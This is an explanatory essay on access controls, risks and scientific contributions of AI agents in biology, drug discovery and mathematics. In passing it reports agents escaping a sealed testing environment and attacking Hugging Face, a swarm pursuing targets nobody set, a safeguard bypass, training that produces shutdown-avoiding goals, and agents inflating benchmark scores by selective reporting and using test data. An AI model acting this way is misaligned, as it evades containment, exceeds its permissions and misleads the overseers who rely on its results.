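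To get access from OpenAI, an organisation must show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use for the model, proper governance and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance checks for applicants outside government. Customers must then limit access to authorised staff and have qualified people review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or another important decision. Anthropic likewise exempts some users from its classifiers, and it manually reviews their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies.

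Vetting can also give defenders a head start like the one Zuckerberg would give the government. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered the model to selected US government and allied partners for early warning of outbreaks, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to computer security when it initially limited Mythos Preview to a small set of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive programme. The head start is useful only if the developer can identify the defenders in advance, and public health agencies are easier to identify than the volunteers who maintain free software.

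### Monitoring after approval

The last part of the mechanism is monitoring. Teran reports OpenAI's conclusion that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need to question an AI system for weeks or months, which gives a monitor many chances to notice. If a monitor had only a 20% chance of noticing each dangerous request, and those chances were independent, the probability of it missing 30 such requests in a row would be about 0.12%. They probably aren't independent, because a cover story that deceives the monitor once may deceive it again, so the real probability could be far higher.

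Companies with trade secrets often don't want a developer to keep their conversations. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore stores the conversations in the customer's own infrastructure, while automated software looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that in the public beta, which opened on 23 November 2026, the customer's security team reviews flagged conversations and reports back, while Anthropic receives only information about the alerts. This makes monitoring acceptable to more companies, but Anthropic has to depend on customers to investigate their own staff.

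### Small and poorer laboratories

Vetting requirements such as enterprise-grade security and controls against disloyal staff are easier for a drug company with a compliance department to meet than for a laboratory of five people. Access has also depended on location. OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified US enterprise customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, and Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. If the chemist looking for a malaria drug worked in a country where malaria is common, she might have been among the last to get access, even though her patients had the greatest need.

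Developers have since widened access. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, and in October its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories. The plan covers only US universities, as Infobae notes, so it does more for small laboratories than for poor countries. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and says it plans to reach more of the scientific community, including international partners.

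Supporters can also reply that rejected laboratories can still use the restricted version, and that it keeps improving. That helps an ecologist or a hospital statistician, but not a group studying a dangerous virus. Still, inequality is a weaker objection to the principle of giving access according to risk than to current practice, because a public body could pay for vetting and security at small laboratories, or run a secure service for several of them to share. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, might do this, although its stated purposes are to speed up research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

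### Companies as gatekeepers

Graded access leaves a few companies to decide which scientists may use the strongest tools. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that each provider sets its own rules for which users count as trusted and when to suspend them, without consistent standards or independent oversight. A company also has a commercial reason to approve a large customer and little reason to spend hours investigating a small one. This objection is a more modest version of Zuckerberg's complaint that restriction concentrates power, and it holds even if the companies mean well.

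Government involvement can also create problems. In June 2026, after reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Fable was the version for the general public, so people with no interest in biology or hacking lost access too.

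Outside testing is a partial remedy. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with its biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards blocked every such request throughout. The episode suggests that independent testers can find faults a developer has missed, and that developers sometimes fix them quickly.

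However, testing a model is easier than reviewing a decision to deny a laboratory access. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University suggests that developers confidentially notify a regulator about models with serious hacking abilities, assess the risks and give different users different levels of access. Regulators could extend the idea to biology by publishing vetting criteria and hearing appeals. That would reduce companies' discretion but give the state more power, which some supporters of broad deployment would dislike just as much.

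### Vetted users who turn hostile

Credentials show where people work but give only indirect evidence of their intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would probably have passed any ordinary check for access to a biology model. An outsider might also steal a vetted user's password, or a state might use a real research institute as cover.

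OpenAI's defences against this include identity checks, restrictions on access within each organisation, and reviews of suspicious activity, which can lead it to withdraw access. But for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI chose not to use automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. A reviewer might therefore discover misuse only after the user had the answer. Revoking access would prevent further requests, which might be enough if the project needed months of help, but the user would keep what they had already learned.

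As another defence, developers train even the versions for vetted users to refuse requests that would enable weapons. SecureBio stresses the value of these refusals because a developer may switch off the classifiers for trusted users. Refusals are less useful against an expert insider whose requests closely resemble legitimate work.

Vetting still reduces the number of people who could misuse the restricted abilities. Suppose a public release reaches 100 million people and a vetted one reaches 20,000. If would-be attackers were equally common in both groups, the vetted release would reach one for every 5,000 reached by the public release, even before any background checks. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of vetting, because an approved virologist is far more likely to succeed in an attack than a random member of the public, having training, equipment and perhaps access to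 pathogens already. But someone with those advantages may also need an agent's help much less.

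## The case against general-purpose autonomous systems

Graded access restricts who may use an agent's riskiest abilities, but it leaves developers free to make agents as general and independent as they can. Some researchers object to the design itself. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face want developers to stop short of full autonomy. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, wants to build AI that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Many employees and executives of AI companies that sell agents take a milder position. They would slow development until safeguards catch up, but they do not oppose deployment as such.

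### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort AI systems by how much control has passed from people to the model:

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
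| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs | Nothing |

The group reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research, then listed 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how increasing autonomy affects each one. A simple processor's mistake may be only a wrong sentence, but a multi-step agent can base later steps on its mistake. Security changes most at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and may open a breach that nobody foresaw. At lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block contact with outside parties.

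Some benefits also grow with autonomy, notably assistance and efficiency. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless find many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit. They identify more sources of risk at higher levels of autonomy, but their analysis is qualitative, so it can't establish how fast the risk grows or whether the benefit grows faster.

Much depends on what counts as full autonomy. The agent in the malaria example wrote and ran a docking script, which would put it at the top of the table along with most current coding agents. But the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a sealed environment might still count as semi-autonomous, which Mitchell and colleagues prefer. A ban on all agent-written code would rule out much of what software firms already use. If agents may write and run code inside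 a sealed environment, safety depends on their staying inside it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment before they attacked Hugging Face.

Mitchell and colleagues warn against giving up control by recalling a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people found the error only by checking one warning system against another. The example supports a human veto over rare and grave decisions. It applies less well to an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, because a person who has to approve each one may soon stop reading them.

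### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another uses the theories to answer questions and gives a probability with each answer. If the malaria chemist used it, she could learn how likely each drug was to block the enzyme and which experiment would best decide between two theories, but she would have to carry out the work herself. The system would still be general-purpose, since it could answer questions on any subject. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

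Bengio and colleagues argue that current training can produce unintended goals, such as avoiding shutdown, because developers train models to imitate people and then reward them for outcomes. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, but the worst case is human extinction, so they invoke the precautionary principle and would avoid experiments that might cause it. This principle alone can't settle the matter when delay also leads to deaths. It is more persuasive if a safer design would preserve much of the benefit, as they claim.

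*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system might stay honest. Software first labels the training text so that "a newspaper claimed X" is treated as a fact about the newspaper, while X itself remains an open question. The predictor, Q, then learns to estimate P(y | x), the probability that a statement y is true given a context x and the data. Training never rewards Q for what happens after people act on its answers, so it does not favour answers that would steer the world towards a particular outcome. When the system is in use, Q also estimates how likely it is that releasing an answer would cause harm, and a guardrail withholds the answer if that risk is too far above the risk of staying silent.

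The safety argument is that serious harm would require Q to understate danger many times in a consistent pattern, which few possible predictors would do by accident. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among candidates that are about equally far from the ideal, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. To take invented values, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but how reassuring the bound is depends on those reasons. They also specify what the labelling software must do but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

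LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes clear that its argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A poisoner could still use a predictor with no goals to find the most toxic molecule, unless the guardrail withheld the answer. Scientist AI is therefore mainly a defence against unsanctioned action by an AI, and its operators would still need something like graded access to prevent misuse.

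Ordinary software could also easily turn the predictor into an agent. It would query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and repeat, as the agent loop does with a language model. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and LawZero is researching agentic extensions. They reply that the agency would then be in code that people can inspect, with a guardrail to check each action. That is a good answer for an operator who wants the guardrail, but someone who had downloaded the model could leave the guardrail out. The reply therefore works against misuse only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

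### How much specialised tools could deliver

The appeal of giving up autonomy depends on how much benefit remains without it. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs no human-like agency to generate scientific hypotheses or design good experiments. They also suggest making an AI safer by limiting its knowledge to one field, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold are already limited in roughly this way. A protein predictor that can't write a fraudulent email or search a colleague's files can still save a biologist from running a long experiment. If the hard part of finding a drug is predicting how molecules behave, specialised tools could supply most of the benefit, and people could connect the tools themselves.

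No finished Scientist AI exists to compare with an agent, so this claim is still untested. It is most plausible where a trained team needs only a single prediction to proceed. A small laboratory with no programmer would lose more by giving up agents, because it may need one to run the tools at all. Software firms would probably lose the most, because programming consists largely of writing, running and revising code, and an AI that can't do this leaves most of the work to people.

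Specialised tools are dual-use too, as Urbina's group showed when it redirected a drug-design model towards toxic molecules. Supporters of specialised tools can reply that each one endangers only its own field and that an attacker still has to supply the plan and the other skills. This is an obstacle for a novice, but much less of one for a state laboratory or a trained chemist. A world with only specialised tools might therefore have fewer capable attackers without making the most capable ones less dangerous.

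### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined world, hundreds of people might each destroy a city out of ideological hatred, for revenge or just to see what would happen. The threat of punishment would not stop people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves, whom he calls the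 "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at cooperating and at preventing acts that could cause it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

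A weapon does not have to be easy to make to threaten civilisation if one use is enough. Bostrom considers a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to produce. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear device, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release. General-purpose agents might make such a weapon easier to produce by doing the work of some of the five people.

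Bostrom appeals to the law of large numbers, and the arithmetic behind the argument is short. If each of n people independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that a given person does not is 1 − p, and the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one person does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−np), so the result depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of catastrophes. These examples use invented values:

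| People with access (n) | Chance per person (p) | Expected catastrophes (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0002 | 0.02% |

People do not act independently, since an ideology or a widely reported attack can inspire many of them at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that events make each of 100 million users ten times as dangerous as in the 63% example, and a 90% chance that none of them is dangerous at all. The expected number of catastrophes is still one, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% to about 10%. If the bad case occurs, about ten catastrophes follow. Such clustering lowers the risk to civilisation if a single catastrophe would end it, and raises the risk if civilisation could survive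 one catastrophe but not ten.

Users also don't all have the same p, though this hardly changes the total probability. If 1,000 people each have a 1-in-1,000 chance and everyone else has none, the total is still 63%. How the risk is distributed matters for policy, because vetting might identify many of those 1,000 people but would be useless if all 100 million users posed the same very small risk.

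The formula also leaves out defence. If screening, vaccines and police work stop a share d of attempts, the expected number becomes np(1 − d). Stopping 90% of attempts would lower the 63% to 9.5%, and stopping 99% would lower it to about 1%, if the attempts don't all exploit the same gap.

The greatest weakness is that nobody has a good estimate of p or of how much AI changes it. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies to Bostrom that he has yet to see data showing a trend towards individuals doing more damage with guns, germs or hacking. He also warns that focusing on extreme cases can lead to bad policy. A sudden jump in what individuals can do might not show up in past data, but the 63% remains an illustration until someone measures p. Bostrom thinks uncertainty also limits what modest remedies can achieve. Because the number of attackers needed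 for devastation could range over several orders of magnitude, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

Bostrom thinks it would be unrealistic and ruinous for people to stop inventing things. His general remedy for dangerous individuals is intensive preventive policing, which he illustrates with a surveillance device worn around everyone's neck. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. That would be graded access to a specialised tool. His argument therefore counts against giving everyone certain abilities, whether or not the system that provides them is autonomous.

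### Calls to slow development

Bostrom would also slow dangerous technologies so that protective ones come first. The same idea underlies *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories urge the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that these tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

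Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued in September that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in the attack on Hugging Face a swarm of agents had pursued targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he believes an extra year or two of research on alignment (making models behave as people intend) could now greatly reduce the risk.

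Amodei proposed that outside evaluators get employee-like access to AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation, including audits and speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI. Someone could accept all of this and still want to offer today's agents to everyone. His forecast is a personal judgment, and he has a commercial interest in a slowdown that also binds his rivals.

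### Rivals who don't hold back

If only some developers show restraint, others may take their place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. Restraint by one company may also fail to make anyone safer. Bostrom thinks one actor's caution would do "basically nothing" if the danger is that everyone can easily use a destructive technology. If one company withheld a system, the public would lose its benefits and attackers would use another system.

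Amodei's plan is meant to change these incentives. Embedded evaluators could verify that each company was keeping its promises, and a law could bind companies that had made none. To preserve the American lead, he would also restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This makes a global agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, and that Trump also rejected a slowdown. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.

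Even without an agreement, a delay can help if it gives defenders time to prepare. They would have only until someone else releases an equivalent system, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimate would take a few months at most.

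## What agents have contributed to drug design and scientific discovery

Delaying agents, or relying on specialised tools alone, means losing whatever agents would have delivered. As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Specialised software has contributed more than agents to the candidates nearest to approval. Agents have achieved more in mathematics, where a computer can check some results within hours, than in medicine, where the decisive check takes years.

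### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes this activity, then modify it until it is potent, safe enough and easy for the body to absorb. After tests in cells and animals, the company asks regulators for permission to give it to people. The trade publication PharmaVoice puts the whole process at up to 15 years and $2.6 billion.

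AI saves time mainly in the early steps of drug development. Software can search genetic data for targets, generate molecules that should fit them and predict which will be toxic, so chemists have fewer to make and test. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a project in which Insilico Medicine, a developer of such software, went from finding a target to naming a drug candidate in roughly 18 months. The company's *AI Meets IPF* claims an average of 13 months from the start of a project to a candidate, against 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. If the two figures are comparable, the saving is 17 to 35 months, or about 10% to 20% of a 15-year process. However, the company has a commercial interest in the estimate, and its projects may have been easier than average.

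Trials in people then take years, and most drugs fail in them. AIAIAI.FYI relays these typical figures from the FDA:

| Stage | People in the trial | Usual duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

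Multiplied together, these shares mean that a drug entering phase 1 has only a 6% to 7% chance of getting through phase 3. AI can help a company recruit patients and draft documents for regulators, but it can't shorten a year-long course of treatment. The company also has to manufacture the drug in large, uniform batches, and regulators have to examine the evidence. Choosing better candidates could therefore matter more than finding them sooner. If AI raised the phase 2 rate from 33% to 50% and changed nothing else, the same number of candidates would yield about 50% more medicines.

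### Rentosertib

Insilico used AI to find the target of its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live only two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs, according to PharmaVoice. One program ranked a protein called TNIK as a promising target, and a second generated molecules to block it. Zuojun Xu, who leads the drug's latest trial, says in a company announcement (Insilico Medicine, 2026) that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

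*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. The main measure was safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each group taking the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons patients stopped treatment.

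As a secondary measure of lung function, the researchers tracked forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives it a range of about −11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain the result. Picking the best of three dosing schedules also makes an overestimate more likely. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* notes that the researchers called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive" and asked for longer trials with more varied patients.

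A phase 3 trial of rentosertib is now under way, and doctors gave the first patient a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial will run at 47 centres in China and mainly measure the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Zuojun Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. Phase 3 and approval alone will probably take longer than the time AI saved at the start of the drug's development.

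### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. Takeda (2026) compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an established pill, in two phase 3 trials:

| Result by week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
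| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Serious adverse events, both trials | 3.0% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

A later trial compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a newer pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. The European regulator has also begun a review.

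These results are much stronger than rentosertib's, but AI's contribution to them is less clear. BioSpace describes the drug as designed with AI, whereas AIAIAI.FYI says that label is disputed because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The drug's target, the protein TYK2, wasn't new, since Sotyktu already blocked it.

Psoriasis patients would also have had other new options without zasocitinib. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that up to 55% of patients on Icotyde, a recently approved pill from Johnson & Johnson, improved by at least 90% on a standard psoriasis scale by week 16. The figures for zasocitinib were 52% and 61%. The comparison is only approximate because different trials enrol different patients. Zasocitinib's added benefit for patients is its advantage over drugs like Icotyde, which is much smaller than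 its advantage over a placebo.

### Failures and success rates

Boston Consulting Group counted 75 AI-linked drugs and vaccines that had entered trials, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Several have disappointed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got beyond phase 1. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, shelved three drugs in 2025 to cut costs, after poor results for its leading candidate.

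Recursion's more promising drug, REC-4881, came from Takeda. AI identified its mechanism as a possible way to treat an inherited condition in which hundreds or thousands of precancerous growths form in the bowel. In an early trial that should finish in 2027, PharmaVoice reports a median reduction of 43% in these growths over three months. Finding a new use for an existing compound can save years of chemistry, but the company still has to show that the drug helps patients with this condition.

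Investment has grown faster than clinical evidence. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not tested a drug in people or announced which drugs it is developing, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

It is still uncertain whether AI picks better drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported in November 2026 that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance beyond phase 2, against 29% across the industry. PharmaVoice had warned in July that AI drugs' better record in phase 1 might not last in phase 2. PYMNTS acknowledges that the data are limited. If the 45% came from 9 successes in 20 trials, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 23% to 68%, which includes the industry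 average. A company may also advance a drug because it needs good news for investors, or raise its success rate by choosing targets that other firms have already proved. The 45% is encouraging, but only phase 3 results can show that these companies find more drugs that work.

### Robin, the enzyme system and the Evo viruses

People directed the drug projects at Insilico and Nimbus, and used software for particular steps. Robin, a system of several agents from the nonprofit FutureHouse, did more of the reasoning itself. Ghareeb and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents searched the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and listed drugs that might have this effect. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory and gave the data to the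 agents, which analysed them and proposed further experiments.

This led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, another eye disease. Ripasudil increased waste clearance in the cells. Its existing safety record could help it reach patients sooner, but nobody has shown that it preserves their sight. Robin is good evidence that agents can connect scattered findings, choose useful experiments and learn from the results.

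A discovery in September 2026 was harder to attribute. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A Copenhagen group then told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something, but after that much work the group would probably have published much of it anyway. Scientists often give agents unpublished data and half-formed ideas, and without a record of what a model received, outsiders can't tell its contribution from the user's.

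Supporters and critics of broad access both cite an experiment with Evo, a family of models trained on DNA. In 2025, Brian Hie's group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The group built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these viruses killed *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to the natural virus the group had based its designs on. Doctors could one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

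To critics, the same result shows that a model can write an entire working viral genome. These viruses are among the simplest known and can't infect people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. About 95% of the designs failed, and expert biologists had to find the 16 that worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a novice could design a human virus, but it weakens any claim that AI can't design whole viruses. A rule limited to general-purpose agents would have covered neither Evo nor Urbina's drug-design model.

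### Mathematics

Agents can attempt a proof thousands of times without a laboratory. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This famous conjecture from 1859 holds that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of a function, all lie on one line. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on that line, up from the previous best of about 42% in 2020. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents.

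Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for gaps. The proof also passed a check in Lean, software that verifies every logical step. An independent proof by a different method later gave the same result. The figure jumped so far that it is hard to argue the advance was about to happen anyway.

OpenAI's best-known result is less settled. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents produced a proof that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the flow. The proof doesn't cover the case without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. It passed a check in Lean, but Lean can only confirm that a formal statement follows from its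 assumptions. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary mathematics, and they had not finished when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were also close to the result. They had worked for about a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex agent, building on a research programme by two other mathematicians. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they posted proofs for two related systems of equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts. Whichever account is right, the pair's work suggests that mathematicians might soon have reached a similar result without OpenAI's swarm, though perhaps not without agents.

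On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The manuscripts therefore can't all be counted as established theorems, and even a correct theorem may be trivial or already known. At two weeks per manuscript, one referee would need about 28 years of full-time work to review them all.

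Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a field or topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They conclude that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research in areas like theirs. They may be right, but the unchecked part could contain many more errors or repeat known results.

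Some of the time that agents save goes into checking their work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech questioned 637 American and British scientists. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

### Tests on real research problems

Agents have looked less capable as scientists in controlled tests. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks, in fields from genomics to geology. Each task already had a specialised model that predicted, for example, where a drug might bind to a protein or how much carbon a forest would hold. The agent had 12 hours and eight powerful processors to improve on the best published model. For measures where higher is better, Zhong and colleagues calculated the improvement as (s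 − b) / |b| × 100%, where b is the published score and s is the agent's.

On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the best published result. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a mean improvement of 10.4%, but more than half of that came from two benchmarks. On those two, it reduced errors in electrical grid simulations by 64.4% and improved the analysis of Mars images by 46.4%. Its mean improvement on the other 18 was about 5%.

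Most gains came from standard engineering, such as adjusting the rate at which a model learns or replacing one of its parts. On one of the Mars tasks, Claude nearly doubled the score by switching to a well-known object detector. Zhong and colleagues found few changes that relied on knowledge of the scientific problem. Extra instructions on generating ideas and managing experiments raised Claude's mean gain to 20.1%, so the agents' setup had been part of what limited them. A good engineer could probably have found many of these improvements, but research groups often don't have one available.

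The agents also needed supervision. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks with the original code and data. In five of them it inflated its score, for example by reporting only favourable results or using the test data to choose a model. For the main study, they hid the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring, and auditors found no such cheating. A laboratory that lets an agent assess its own research may therefore get false discoveries.

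In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) left more of the scientific judgment to agents. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished machine learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the agents' engineering was evidently not enough to produce research that experts in the subject would accept.

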